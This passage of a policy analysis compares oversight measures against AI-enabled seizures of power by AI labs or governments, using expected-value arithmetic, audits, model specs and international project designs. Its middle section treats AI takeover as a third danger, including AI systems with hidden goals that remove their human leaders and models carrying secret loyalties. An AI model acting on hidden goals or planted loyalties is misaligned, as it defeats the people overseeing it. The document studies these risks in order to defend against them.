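The table leaves out joint seizures. If private meetings between officials and lab leaders under A raised the chance of a joint seizure by 0.6 points, A would do more harm than good even if every kind of seizure were equally bad. Such an increase is less likely under B, because the plotters would have to win over several bodies.

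### When the effect depends on who governs

A single figure for the rise in government risk averages over restrained and abusive governments. Suppose measure A raises the risk by 0.4 points if every government in the period is restrained, but by 2 points if an abusive government holds the power at any time. If *q* is the chance of the second case, the expected rise is 0.4 + 1.6*q* points. This equals the one-point rise in the table when *q* is 37.5%.

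If the two kinds of seizure are equally bad, A stops helping when the expected rise reaches 1.5 points, at about a 69% chance of an abusive government. If a government-led seizure is twice as bad, A stops helping at about a 22% chance.

The 69% limit is easier to reach than it seems because it applies to the whole period, not just to the present government. If each presidential term had a 15% chance of bringing in an abusive government, and the terms were independent, the chance of at least one in seven terms would be 68%. Real elections are not independent, since the same party may win several in a row, so the actual chance would be lower than 68%. The example still shows why trust in the current president is a poor reason to adopt a permanent power.

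An abusive government might also be worse at restraining the labs, because its inspectors may be loyalists who overlook what a friendly chief executive is doing. If A lowered the risk from labs by only 0.8 points under such a government, it would no longer lower the total risk if the chance of an abusive government were above about 48%.

### How bad each kind of seizure would be

The severity weights are partly moral judgements, but much of the disagreement about them is over factual questions, such as how long the new regime would last, what its leader would want, how far its power would reach, and what would be left to oppose it.

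A regime that no longer needs human helpers could be very hard to remove, and 80,000 Hours adds that an AI-run government could preserve a dictator's values after his death. This would be true whether a lab's chief executive or a president seized power. With weaker AI, the two cases may differ. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson said that if a coup relied on fairly limited drones, the existing armed forces might take back control after a while. He thought the plotters would therefore probably need some source of legitimacy, such as the president's support. That suggests a government-led seizure would be harder to reverse in the near term, so the calculation should give it more weight.

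Davidson also thinks it matters a lot how many people seize power. Ten people are better than one, because they have to compromise and are less likely to all be psychopaths. He expects lab chief executives to be more competent than heads of state, and he thinks most people underrate how much competence matters, for example in handling a pandemic or preventing a war. But a competent ruler with bad aims would also be better at finding and crushing opponents. Davidson also considers a ruler's aims, and he most wants a ruler who lets many different views flourish and does not impose his own. It is hard to see why either lab leaders or presidents would be much better in this respect, especially since the ones who try to seize power are likely to be worse than average.

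A seizure of power in one country may leave the rest of the world free, which limits the harm and keeps some outside pressure on the regime. How far the harm spreads depends more on the country than on who seizes power. If China's leader used AI to secure permanent control of China, Davidson would regard it as a permanent loss for the world, but other countries could remain democracies. A country with a long lead in AI could extend its influence abroad much further. Davidson imagines the United States selling India AI systems that are secretly loyal to American interests, or giving a few Indian politicians exclusive access to superintelligent AI. A lab that sold disloyal systems worldwide might reach many countries even sooner.

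The severity also depends on which institutions survive. A president who cancels an election may leave in place state governments, newspapers and an opposition party that can organise against him. A chief executive who controls a secretly loyal robot army could ignore all of them. But a company might exercise its power quietly and leave elections in place, giving the public some chance of recovering control.

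To turn these considerations into a weight, the analyst can divide each kind of seizure into a reversible and a permanent version. Suppose a reversible seizure is a fifth as bad as a permanent one. If half of government-led seizures and four-fifths of lab-led ones would be permanent, their average weights are 0.6 and 0.84, so a government-led seizure is about 0.7 times as bad. If the proportions are swapped, it is 1.4 times as bad. Measure A passes in both cases, but only narrowly in the second, where its result is 0.93 against a limit of 1.

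The measure may change how severe a seizure of power is. If courts and legislators know what a lab's models can do, they may be able to keep a seizure from becoming permanent even when they fail to prevent it. In that case the analyst should list reversible and permanent seizures as separate outcomes, because a single average weight for all seizures would hide this benefit.

### AI takeover as a third danger

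The calculation should also include the possibility that AI systems might seize power for themselves. Oversight can affect the probability of an AI takeover, which may be much worse than anything a human dictator would do. If it is, a small change in its probability can outweigh everything else in the calculation.

In a summary of its coup report on the forum LessWrong, Forethought argued that the case for working to prevent coups is strong even if human takeover is only a tenth as bad as AI takeover, because so few people work on the problem. A reader objected that on this assumption a coup might be good, because a human dictator could end the race between AI developers, which causes much of the risk of AI takeover. The reader concluded that anyone who puts the chance of AI takeover above 10% should think it good to make human takeover more likely.

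The 10% figure comes from the same kind of arithmetic. Suppose human takeover has a weight of 1 and AI takeover a weight of 10. Suppose also that the chance of human takeover rises by one percentage point, drawn proportionally from all other futures. If 20% of those futures would have ended in AI takeover, the chance of AI takeover falls by 0.2 points. At a weight of 10, that is a gain of 2, which exceeds the loss of 1. If only 5% would have ended that way, the gain is 0.5 and the increase does net harm. At 10%, the gain equals the loss.

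The weak point is the reader's stated assumption of proportionality, which one reply in the thread argued is probably false. Someone who stages a coup with AI has to trust the AI with enormous power, and can't use many people to supervise it because most people oppose the coup. If the AI then hands control to the plotter, it was probably well aligned, meaning it pursued the goals its users intended. In that case AI takeover was unlikely anyway, and the coup mostly replaced futures in which nobody would have seized power.

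A second reply doubted that a successful coup shows so much about the AI. An AI with goals of its own might keep a human leader while he is useful and remove him later. A country that let a coup happen has probably also neglected security and alignment audits, so it could still lose control of its AI afterwards. Competition with other countries might also continue. The first writer answered that a country with a large lead could probably end the international race too, but conceded that this would not work if the race was close.

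These replies seem enough to reject the idea that coups are good, since that idea depends on a coup preventing AI takeovers that would otherwise have happened. But they do not remove the problem for the calculation. Measure A lowers the chance of human takeover by a net 0.5 points. If a fifth of the futures in which it prevents a human takeover later end in AI takeover, the chance of AI takeover rises by 0.1 points. With AI takeover weighted 10 times as heavily as human takeover, the weighted rise is 1 point, twice what A gained. If only a twentieth of those futures end in AI takeover, the weighted rise is 0.25 points and A still lowers the total risk.

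The direct effects of a measure on AI takeover could easily be larger. An inspector who looks for a secret loyalty to the chief executive might find that the model has goals of its own. If this lowered the chance of AI takeover by 0.2 points, the reduction would count for 2 at a weight of 10, and A's break-even severity would rise from 1.5 to 3.5. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that alignment audits make it harder for both people and AI systems to tamper with a model's objectives. Some measures lower one risk but raise another. Merging the labs into one national project would remove the competitive pressure to neglect safety, but it would also make it much easier for one person to control the best AI.

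The weight of 10 is open to dispute. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover. Developers train AI systems to be kind and honest and can monitor them closely, while evolution often rewarded selfishness in people. The people most willing to seize power are likely to be unusually selfish or cruel, and a human dictator might be sadistic or vengeful, which an AI probably would not be. Davidson also expects an AI able to take over to be competent enough to avoid enormous mistakes, although a human who followed AI advice could avoid them too.

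In *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson also gives serious reasons to think that AI takeover could be worse. If an AI has seized power, the attempt to align it has at least partly failed, so today's polite chatbots are a poor guide to its goals. Future systems may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward them for success and hardly at all for kindness, and such a system might use the future for something that people find worthless. Davidson calls the piece a rough research note and says he is less confident in its conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy, who had spent time at the Center on Long-Term Risk, recalled that people who had previously discussed the question mostly concluded that human takeover is probably better in expectation.

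An analyst could reasonably try weights for AI takeover from 1 to 10, and a weight below 1 for readers whom Davidson convinces. At a weight of 10, a rise of 0.05 points in the chance of AI takeover would cancel A's benefit, and nobody can estimate a change that small. So a measure that plausibly lowers that chance has a large advantage over one that might raise it, even if their effects on human coups look the same.

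The outcomes also have to remain mutually exclusive. Commenters in the Forethought thread were unsure whether to call it human or AI takeover if a dictator believes he is in charge but his AI systems are certain to replace him eventually. One sensible rule is to call it AI takeover if the dictator could no longer switch the systems off. The analyst has to use the same rule when calculating the risk with and without the measure.

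### Common errors

Parts of a government can stop one another, and the easiest mistake is to treat them as one actor. Davidson argued on the Future of Life Institute Podcast that letting the government set limits on AI would not make a coup easy, because many officials would have to take part and the companies would notice odd restrictions and could go public. He also thinks that broad limits that block everyone from staging a coup are much safer than a power to make AI loyal to the head of state. This is a good argument for measure B, but it gives little support to measure A, where everyone involved may report to the same person.

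An analyst can avoid the mistake by estimating the change in risk from each part of the government separately. B's 0.1-point rise might combine a 0.4-point rise in the risk from agency staff, who see more of the models, with a 0.3-point fall in the risk from the president, whom Congress can now watch more closely. If so, better vetting of staff could make the total risk from government lower than it was before B.

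People also add up probabilities that depend on one another. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a president seizes power by getting early access to a model, and a 2% chance that he does so by replacing soldiers with loyal AI. The total is 4% only if no plot uses both, and it is 2% if every successful plot needs both. Benefits can overlap too. Two inspection schemes that each catch half of all lab plots would together reduce a 3% risk to 0.75% if they caught plots independently, but only to 1.5% if they caught the same ones. Wiener makes this point about exposure to several pollutants at once, where the combined effect may be larger or smaller than the sum of the separate effects.

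Closing one route to power leaves more time for the others. If nobody seizes power through a lab in year ten, a president still has twenty years in which to try. This effect is small when the risks are small. If the chance of each kind of seizure is constant over time, eliminating a 3% risk from labs raises a 4% risk from government to only about 4.06%, but eliminating a 30% risk from labs raises a 40% risk from government to about 50%. People who can't seize power through a lab may also turn to the government. A chief executive who can't hide a secret loyalty from inspectors might offer his help to an ambitious president, which could increase the government risk far more than the extra time does.

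The offset ratio of 0.67 for measure A is less precise than it looks, because the numbers used to calculate it were guesses. If lab risk could fall by anywhere from 0.5 to 2.5 points and government risk could rise by anywhere from 0.3 to 2 points, the offset ratio could be anywhere from 0.12 to 4. An analyst should report that range and explain which assumptions produce each end of it.

A measure with a small net benefit can also be less safe than it looks. A measure that lowered the risk from labs by 2.9 points and raised the risk from government by 2.8 would have a net benefit of 0.1 points. A rule that lowered the risk from labs by 0.1 points and did nothing else would have the same net benefit but would be much safer. With the first measure, a small error in either estimate could turn the net benefit into a net harm, and the country would need to prepare for a very different danger. Even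 measure B, which does well on every test here, leaves a 5.9% chance that somebody seizes power.

### When it is unclear whether a measure helps at all

For many real measures, the ranges will be so wide that nobody can tell whether the net effect is good or bad. The analyst can still try different combinations of assumptions and see where the answer changes. The table below does this for measure A, using the earlier figures for restrained and abusive governments. Each entry is the net benefit in points, with a lab-led seizure given a weight of 1. Negative numbers mean A does net harm.

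| Chance of an abusive government | Government-led seizure half as bad | Equally bad | Three times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.14 | 0.78 | −0.66 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.30 | −2.10 |
| 80% | 0.66 | −0.18 | −3.54 |

Measure A helps in five of the nine cases, but the harm in its worst case is about three times the benefit in its best. Suppose B adds nothing to the risk from government under a restrained government and 0.3 points under an abusive one, which is close to the 0.1 points assumed earlier. B then helps in all nine cases, by 0.48 to 1.17 points. The nine cases are not equally likely, and another analyst might choose different ones, but A would be the better choice only under quite unusual assumptions.

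Readers can also use the table to decide what to investigate. Someone who is sure that a government-led seizure is three times as bad doesn't need to study the chance of an abusive government, because A fails at every value in the table. Someone who considers the two equally bad has strong reason to study that chance if their estimate of it is near 69%. Wiener recommends this approach for side effects in general, advising analysts to investigate one only if the answer could improve the decision enough to outweigh the expense and delay of the investigation.

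A government may also be able to try a measure for a limited time. Suppose a measure is equally likely to lower the total risk by one point or to raise it by one point. Adopting it permanently has no expected benefit. If a two-year trial would show which is true with 80% reliability, and the government kept the measure only after a good result, the expected benefit would be 0.3 points (half of 0.8 minus half of 0.2). The trial is worth running if it adds less than 0.3 points of risk.

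The evidence from the trial would have to be indirect, because regulators can't wait for a coup to show that the measure was a mistake. Wiener favours regulation that changes as regulators learn, with monitoring and reviews every few years, but he makes an exception for the most extreme catastrophes, which are too rare and too destructive to learn from. Researchers could plant loyalties in test models and measure how often the inspectors find them. An independent body could also check whether officials had asked for models or information that their work did not require. Good results would be only weak evidence about what a future president might do with the same power.

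A trial is also useful only if someone can end it. A president who has come to rely on early access to models may refuse to give it up, and an expiry date does little good if he can renew the law by himself. Even if the law expires on time, officials will still know how to get around a model's safeguards, and they may have kept a copy of the model. A requirement to publish reports therefore suits a trial much better than a right to hold a lab's models without safeguards. But a trial that is too short may achieve little, because a chief executive who plans to seize power can wait two years.

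Waiting for better evidence also has drawbacks, since protections take time to build. The choice is easier when a measure can be split into parts. If inspecting training data helps under nearly all assumptions but a power to block training helps only under some, a legislature can adopt inspection now and postpone the blocking power until it knows more about how officials would use it.

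## Comparing government oversight with other measures

Oversight is only one way to make it harder to seize power with AI, and a measure that is better than doing nothing may still be worse than an alternative. For each alternative, an analyst can ask whom it restrains, whom it could strengthen, who can disable it, and how it affects other AI risks, such as terrorism or loss of control over AI systems.

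It matters who can switch a measure off, because anyone planning to seize power will want to remove the protections first. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of the protections it recommends, but still thinks they are worth having, partly because some leaders will consider seizing power only if they see a clear opportunity. A leader also finds it harder to justify removing a protection that works well and doesn't slow anyone down.

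### Audits for secret loyalties

A good alignment audit makes it harder for anyone to plant a secret loyalty in an AI model, including a chief executive, an official or a foreign spy. It should also lower the risk of AI takeover.

How well an audit works depends heavily on who runs it. A lab's own staff may catch an engineer who has tampered with a model, but they are unlikely to expose the chief executive who pays them. Officials who answer to the president have good reason to look for models that are secretly loyal to the chief executive, but little reason to report any that are loyal to the president. An audit run by one interested party may therefore protect only that party. It could even help that party seize power, because an auditor who knows what the tests miss also knows how to plant a loyalty that the tests won't detect.

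Forethought recommends independent outside auditors. If a lab refuses to give outsiders full access, Forethought suggests that an internal team could do the deeper search while outsiders do a more limited one. That is better than nothing, but it leaves the most important work to people the chief executive can fire. It would probably be safer to require approval of the model from two audit teams whose employers distrust each other. The lab might choose one team and a bipartisan legislative committee the other.

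Audits do not prevent open loyalty. If a president orders military AI that openly obeys him, the auditors will find that it works as intended. Audits could also remove the hidden off switch in Hadshar's example of a well-meaning lab. Forethought suggests giving autonomous weapons a remote off switch that people control and that works whatever the AI decides. An open switch like this could replace the lab's hidden one, provided that the president is not the only person who can use it.

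### Rules for how AI systems behave

Developers can write a document, called a model spec, that describes how an AI system should behave, and then train the system to follow it. A spec can restrain officials where an audit can't. It could require the AI to put the law above its user's instructions and to refuse to help anyone with a coup. If the training works, this would restrain a president as well as a chief executive, and it should also make the AI less useful to criminals.

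The wording of a spec matters a great deal. In one of Forethought's examples, a lab trains an AI engineer to follow any legal instruction. An executive could tell it to put a secret loyalty into the next model, and it would comply because no law forbids this. In another, developers train a military AI to follow both the law and the head of state but don't make clear which comes first, so it sometimes carries out illegal orders. A good spec would therefore rank the law above any commander and separately forbid the AI to plant secret loyalties or help anyone evade a lab's security.

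Somebody also has to decide what the law means when the two sides in a constitutional crisis disagree. Forethought sees dangers in three approaches. If the AI tries to infer what the author of the spec intended, the author gains far too much power. If it defers completely to a committee or a court, the judges could stage a coup, because the AI might obey an absurd ruling that human soldiers would ignore. If it interprets the text itself, it may act on a loophole that nobody foresaw. Forethought's firmest recommendation is to search for as many difficult cases as possible and test the AI on them before anyone relies on it.

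This problem also affects the Pentagon's demand for AI available for "all lawful uses". An AI trained to follow the law could meet that demand as written. But if the president's own lawyers decided what was lawful, the AI might do almost anything he wanted. It would also do little to stop a leader who first persuaded a friendly court or legislature to change the law.

If a lab publishes its rules, outsiders can compare them with what the AI does and object when the lab weakens them. A lab can change an internal policy whenever it likes, while a law is harder to pass but also harder to repeal. Government contracts are somewhere in between. They bind both sides, but Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed that a government can punish a supplier that insists on its own terms.

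Even a well-trained AI may fail to recognise a plot that its users split into requests that seem innocent. For example, lobbying is legal, and defenders look for software flaws just as attackers do. Forethought therefore wants labs to keep records of use and review them for suspicious patterns, taking each user's duties into account. An abusive government could use those records to find out what its critics were planning. It would be safer to focus the reviews on lab and government staff who use the most powerful models, and to leave the public's conversations alone.

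### Lab security and whistleblower protection

Ordinary security keeps outsiders from accessing a model. This protects the public from thieves and foreign spies, and might stop an AI system from copying itself elsewhere. But it can also strengthen the lab's leaders if they control all access, because nobody else can then use the model or see what they do with it.

Forethought argues that a lab's security has to restrain its most senior people. Several people should have to approve access to a model without safeguards, separate teams should control different stages of development, and more than one person should review all the code. The lab can also compute a digital fingerprint of a model's weights immediately after training and store it in several places. If anyone alters the weights later, their fingerprint will no longer match the stored one, so auditors can check that the model in use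 is the one they examined.

These precautions slow down legitimate work, because researchers often retrain models in small ways during ordinary experiments, and any such change might remove the safeguards. A lab competing closely with rivals will be tempted to make exceptions, especially for its chief executive.

Labs may also need the state's help to protect their models. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, noted that no company then met the third of five security levels set by the American research organisation RAND, so by that standard none could be expected to stop cybercrime groups or hostile insiders. To reach the highest levels, which protect against foreign states, companies may need support from intelligence agencies. The added risk from government is probably small if those agencies only advise on defences, but if they run the systems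 that control access to the models, officials gain much of what they would need to misuse the models.

Whistleblower protection restrains both labs and governments if it covers the employees of each. It adds little to anyone's power, because an employee who reports a plot informs the public without giving officials a new way to command the lab. False reports can cause trouble, but investigators can check them.

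American whistleblower law protects government contractors who report that the public faces a "substantial and specific danger", according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025). Such a danger can be hard to prove for AI, since experts disagree about how likely the dangers are. One proposal would protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would reduce the chance of a catastrophe. This might still not cover someone who suspects a coup, so a law meant to prevent seizures of power should mention such seizures explicitly.

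Whistleblowers also provide less protection as AI replaces staff. A chief executive with ten human colleagues could be reported by any of them, but AI may eventually replace them all. Forethought suggests training AI systems to alert independent outsiders if someone asks for help with a coup. The alerts would have to go to several bodies, because a president who controlled the only channel could ignore reports about himself and use the others to learn a great deal about other people.

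### Access for other institutions and several suppliers

When a model is too dangerous to release publicly, Forethought recommends giving legislators and auditors the same level of access to it as the head of state and the lab's executives. An older model, or a new one with little computing power, would give them far less AI capability.

Forethought proposes different access rules for different AI abilities. It would make AI that helps with strategy widely available, but give hacking tools first to people who secure important systems. Auditors and many lab employees would have access to AI that can do AI research, so that nobody could build a secret loyalty into an AI system without the others being able to detect it. AI that can do weapons research would not be widely shared, and several government bodies would supervise its use.

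Giving the legislature and other parties access to the same AI tools should lower the risk from labs as well as from the president. A legislator could misuse the access to win an election, or leak it to a foreign government, but several parties with the same tools can watch one another. The access is only dependable if the president cannot cut it off. A legislature that gets its AI through an executive agency could lose access during a crisis, when it needs it.

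Buying military AI from several suppliers mainly protects against labs. If one company has planted a loyalty in its systems, it controls only some of the military's AI. Forethought adds that the suppliers must use AI from different labs to design their products, since otherwise one lab could corrupt them all. The other systems must also be able to resist, because five suppliers with equal shares would each control 20% of the systems, twice the share Davidson thought might be enough for a coup if the rest did nothing.

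Buying AI from several suppliers does little to constrain a president, who can ask all of them for AI that obeys him. It should therefore be combined with rules on how the government may use AI.

### A single government-led project

Some people would go much further than these measures and merge all frontier AI development into one government-led project. The aim is usually to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all paid mental work.

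The best argument for such a project is that it could end the race between labs. A company that pauses to fix a safety problem may lose customers to a less careful rival, but a sole developer would not face this risk. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a single project could apply one set of limits to all frontier work, so the least cautious developer would no longer have an advantage. Governments can also provide better security than most companies. 80,000 Hours adds that fewer people could misuse dangerous models if only one organisation had them.

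These benefits are less certain than they seem. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) thought that merging the labs might reduce racing within the West but considered the effect on the race with China uncertain. A faster American project could gain a large enough lead to have time to be careful, or it could frighten China into speeding up. The government could also help several labs with security without merging them. 80,000 Hours warns that trying to concentrate power could itself raise the stakes and encourage reckless behaviour.

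The main argument against a single project is that anyone who captured it would control all frontier AI development. No comparable lab could examine its models, so outsiders would know much less than its staff about how to hide a loyalty in them. If the project used AI to audit its models, the auditing AI might be disloyal too. The armed forces would depend on one supplier, and without competitors the project would have little commercial reason to share its best models. In the same Forethought note, Hadshar and Davidson said it was very unclear whether merging the labs would be good overall, but tentatively guessed that it would be bad because it would concentrate power.

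Adam Thierer objects to government control of AI for broader reasons. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, he rejects both outright ownership and "soft" nationalisation, in which the government takes shares in companies or part of their profits. He had in mind Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the public own half of the large AI companies, and press reports of preliminary talks between Trump administration officials and labs about stakes in the industry. Thierer argues that constant competition in markets shows which ideas work, and that if the government owned part of these companies, officials would have to choose which firms and technologies deserved support.

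Thierer's objection is mostly about innovation and freedom, but it also bears on coups, because the competition he wants to protect lets labs check one another's AI. It applies less strongly to a public share of profits without voting rights, which would give officials money but little control. Thierer would address concerns about AI with broad taxes and general regulation. These could work well for ordinary harms, but they would do little to stop a chief executive whose models were secretly loyal to him unless the regulation also required audits or similar checks.

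A government might create a single project anyway, perhaps in a panic about China. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether it should, and proposes seven safeguards in case it does:

1. Technical teams report dangerous abilities to the leadership quickly, and staff can dissent anonymously through a representative. The emergency channel would resemble one that American agencies use to alert the president, which cut the delay from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year.
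2. Any member of the technical staff can stop a training run, although longer pauses need approval from more senior people. Before work resumes, the team has to present evidence that it is safe.
3. A civilian board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, can approve or forbid large training runs and some internal uses of the models.
4. An audit team checks whether the project follows its own safety rules, while a separate team estimates the risk of catastrophe at each stage.
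5. A verification team outside the core project develops ways to check whether countries are obeying a treaty that limits AI.
6. A planning body, separate from the developers, tracks foreign progress and prepares for crises, including an attempt by people inside the project to seize power.
7. The project sets limits on how much authority AI researchers receive and how much they may speed up the work. If they made development 30 times as fast, people might need to do 30 times as much checking.

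Hastings-Woodhouse designed these safeguards mainly to prevent accidents and loss of control, and treats the wider risk of power concentration as outside the paper's scope. Several would still obstruct a coup by the project's staff, because plotters would have to hide their work from the auditors and from every engineer who could stop a training run.

They would restrain a president much less. The suggested model for the board is an existing nuclear safety board, whose five members the president nominates and the Senate confirms, with no more than three from one party. Three votes would be enough for ordinary decisions. If major decisions required four, the president's party could not make them alone, though the president might nominate a sympathetic fourth member from outside it. The board's authority would also be limited, as far as possible, to technical safety, so a president who wanted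 to use an approved model against his opponents might not need its permission. Responding to an internal coup could require military intervention, which would not help if the president, as commander-in-chief, were leading the coup.

Forethought suggests additions that deal with this more directly. Under its proposal, courts and legislative committees would oversee the project, ideally along with allied countries. The project's rules would forbid anyone to use the AI for personal or party advantage, and several companies would be able to sell access to its models. These changes would make a single project safer, but they are mostly attempts to recreate the separate centres of power that the merger removed, and keeping those centres is probably easier than rebuilding them.

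### An international project based on Intelsat

Several governments could own the project together, which would make it harder for one president to control. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes an especially centralised version of this idea, with a single international facility for developing the most advanced AI and a moratorium everywhere else. This would restrain labs and national leaders, but anyone who gained control of the facility would have no rival.

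Hadshar told Qureshi that she was generally worried about international bodies that centralise all development. She and the philosopher Will MacAskill are more enthusiastic about a model based on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. In her version, an international body would set the terms and contract with several competing frontier developers.

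Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains how the original Intelsat worked. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded it in 1964. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, but important decisions needed another 12.5% from other members, so the United States could not make them without some European support. Later agreements capped the American share at 40%. Private companies competed for contracts to develop the technology, and by 1969 the satellites covered every continent.

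Intelsat shows that a country with a large technical lead will sometimes share control of an important technology. It is weaker evidence that a country would share control of AI it could use to win a war, since armed forces built their own satellite systems. Forethought acknowledges that AI has more important military uses and does not claim that Intelsat is clearly a better model than the alternatives.

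MacAskill sets out a more detailed plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which he describes as work in progress. The founders would be the United States and eight allies, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands. The United States would have 52% of the votes and could make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to train into the AI or whether to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would need the support of at least five allies.

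The plan also includes physical protection against an American takeover. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If the technology allows it, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. These protections seem stronger than votes alone, because a president who ignored the treaty would still need a working model. But the kill switches also give each of the nine founding governments a way to threaten the project.

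MacAskill argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become authoritarian than one democracy, since few democratic leaders want a dictatorship. If each of the coalition's nine leaders independently had a 10% chance of wanting one, the chance that at least six did would be less than one in ten thousand. But their ambitions would not be independent, because democratic decline tends to spread. The United States could also make everyday decisions without the others, so the coalition's protection against authoritarianism would depend largely on whether secret use of a model by American officials counted as a deployment that the allies had to approve.

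The 2026 plan also differs from the version Hadshar described to Qureshi. It would pay "a company or companies" to develop the AI, and members would have to ban frontier training outside the project. With several developers, the project could have each company's AI checked by the others, but a single developer would leave it with much of the weakness of a national project, because allied governments could vote on the model's goals but couldn't tell whether the developer had complied. The version with competing developers would protect better against a lab-led seizure, though it would preserve some of the pressure to race.

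Time may be the biggest obstacle. Belfield proposes a similar partnership between the United States, its allies and companies, which he believes could be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project run by one state or by large technology companies. But he expects such institutions to take years or decades to build. If Davidson is right that the danger could appear and be settled within four years, an international project would have to start before most governments saw a need for it.

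### Releasing models widely

The opposite approach is to let everyone have the most capable models. The strongest version is for a lab to publish the weights, so that anyone with enough computers can run, study and change the model. The lab's leaders lose their exclusive access, and so does any official who had the model early. An opposition party, a newspaper or a foreign democracy could use the same AI to understand what a government was doing. No president could cut off their access, because nobody can recall published weights.

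If the only concern were a small group seizing power, Forethought would recommend making all capabilities public. It does not, because some capabilities, especially those for military research, are dangerous in themselves. Anyone who has a model's weights can try to remove its safeguards. If a lab released the weights and then discovered that the model could help a terrorist design a pathogen, it could not take them back.

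Suppose wide release lowered the total chance of a lab-led or government-led seizure of power by one percentage point but raised the chance of an engineered pandemic by half a point. These numbers are invented, but under them release would do net harm if a pandemic were more than twice as bad as a seizure. The offset ratio is not enough here, because release could look excellent on seizures of power alone while doing most of its harm elsewhere.

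Releasing a model publicly also disperses power less than it seems to. A lab that can run a million copies of a model has a thousand times as much AI labour as an opposition party that can pay for a thousand. The public would usually have an older model than the one the lab uses internally. More people would also need access to computing power to close the gap. 80,000 Hours suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States, and Hadshar favours wider access to computing power more generally.

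Most models add little to what a terrorist can already do, and releasing them widely is a good protection against both kinds of seizure. Sharing the most dangerous models among several trusted institutions gives much of that protection with less risk of misuse. Forethought considers access by a single actor the worst arrangement. It warns that a model nobody is allowed to use is also risky, because someone who got round its safeguards would have sole access.

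### Hadshar's ranking and a sudden seizure

Hadshar hesitated to rank the measures because so few people have studied the problem, but in the interview she leaned towards those that help people understand what is happening. She includes AI tools that the public can use to check facts and make forecasts, and access to frontier AI for legislatures, courts and investigative journalists. She also wants more openness about what labs and governments can do and what deals they make. She considers these the most robust measures because they help in many scenarios, while audits for secret loyalties deal with a narrower danger.

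This is a good argument if power concentrates gradually. People cannot resist a loss of control that they don't notice, and Hadshar expects change to become so fast that people will need AI to decide what deserves their attention. Biased AI could then hide the problem from them. The tools themselves could also be biased, particularly if a frontier lab supplies them, and tools that help citizens coordinate might help plotters too. But there are many more citizens than plotters, so an open tool would probably help citizens more.

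The tools would be less useful in a sudden seizure of power. In South Korea, the public learned of the martial law declaration in time to gather at the National Assembly, but better information would not have helped if obedient robots had already closed the chamber.

The tools might stop a coup that depends on the bluff Singh describes, because a source that officers trusted could show within minutes that the other units had not joined. This would work only while human officers decided what their units did, so AI may weaken this defence even as it improves the tools.

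Public tools could also help before a sudden seizure, when a plotter is still gathering computing power or pushing for an obedient army. The tools would need information, such as published reports on how labs use their models. Hadshar thinks groups such as journalists and judges may be more important checks than the public as a whole. It would be sensible to introduce the tools to these groups first, because training a few thousand people to use a new tool takes less time than winning the trust of millions.

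Her ranking therefore seems right for gradual erosion, but it seems to place specific protections too low if the main worry is a sudden seizure of power. Military AI that refuses illegal orders, and lab security that stops an executive from altering that AI, can work even when nobody outside has noticed the plot. These protections and the audits that check them have to be in place beforehand. Public tools are worth building at the same time, partly because they need no new law and give officials no new power.

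The judgements in this table are rough. Confidence refers to whether a measure raises or lowers the risk of a seizure of power, not to the size of the effect.

| Measure | Likely effect | Confidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab security that also restrains executives | Lowers both risks | Fairly high | Nobody can secretly alter or use a model alone, unless an agency holds the keys |
| Whistleblower protection for lab and government staff | Lowers both risks | Fairly high | It exposes plots without giving anyone power to command a lab |
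| Audits by independent teams that distrust one another | Lowers both risks | Moderate | They can find loyalties to executives or officials, but not open obedience to a president |
| AI that follows the law, with published rules against coups | Lowers both risks | Moderate | It can refuse any plotter, but somebody has to interpret the law |
| Equal access for legislatures, courts and auditors | Lowers both risks | Moderate | Rivals of the president and the labs get the same capabilities |
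| Public tools for checking claims | Lowers both risks | Moderate for erosion, low for a sudden seizure | They help people notice a problem, but may act too slowly |
| Several suppliers of military AI | Lowers the risk from labs and changes the risk from government little | Moderate | One lab can't corrupt everything, but a president can ask all of them for obedience |
| Intelsat-style project with competing developers | May lower both risks | Low | Allies and rival labs add checks, but the United States keeps most everyday control |
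| International project with one developer | Moves risk from private labs to the project and its main government | Low | The allies' votes help, but no comparable lab can check the AI |
| Audits run by one interested party | Moves risk towards that party | Fairly high | The auditor can ignore a loyalty to its own side |
| Single government-led project | Moves risk from labs to government | Fairly high | Whoever captures the project has no domestic rival |
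| Wide release of the most dangerous models | Lowers both risks but moves danger to misuse | Moderate | Exclusive access ends, but nobody can recall the model from terrorists |

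## Designing oversight that also restrains the government

Most measures that lower both risks still need an overseer who can inspect a lab, and some need one who can stop it from training or releasing a model. How dangerous that overseer becomes depends largely on how legislators write the law. They have to decide who holds each power, what must happen before anyone can use it, what evidence and reasons its use requires, who can appeal, who else sees the findings, and when the power expires.

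### Who holds the power

An official who tests a model, interprets the results and orders the penalty can punish a lab on a pretext without persuading anyone else. A legislature can prevent this by giving these jobs to different bodies. A technical agency might run the tests, a commission with members from both parties might decide whether to block the model, and a court might review the decision. A president who wanted to punish a lab would then need false results from the testers and votes from the commissioners.

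Dividing oversight authority makes decisions slower and requires more people to handle sensitive material. It fails if one person can appoint or dismiss everyone involved. Staggered fixed terms help because a new president inherits most of the commissioners.

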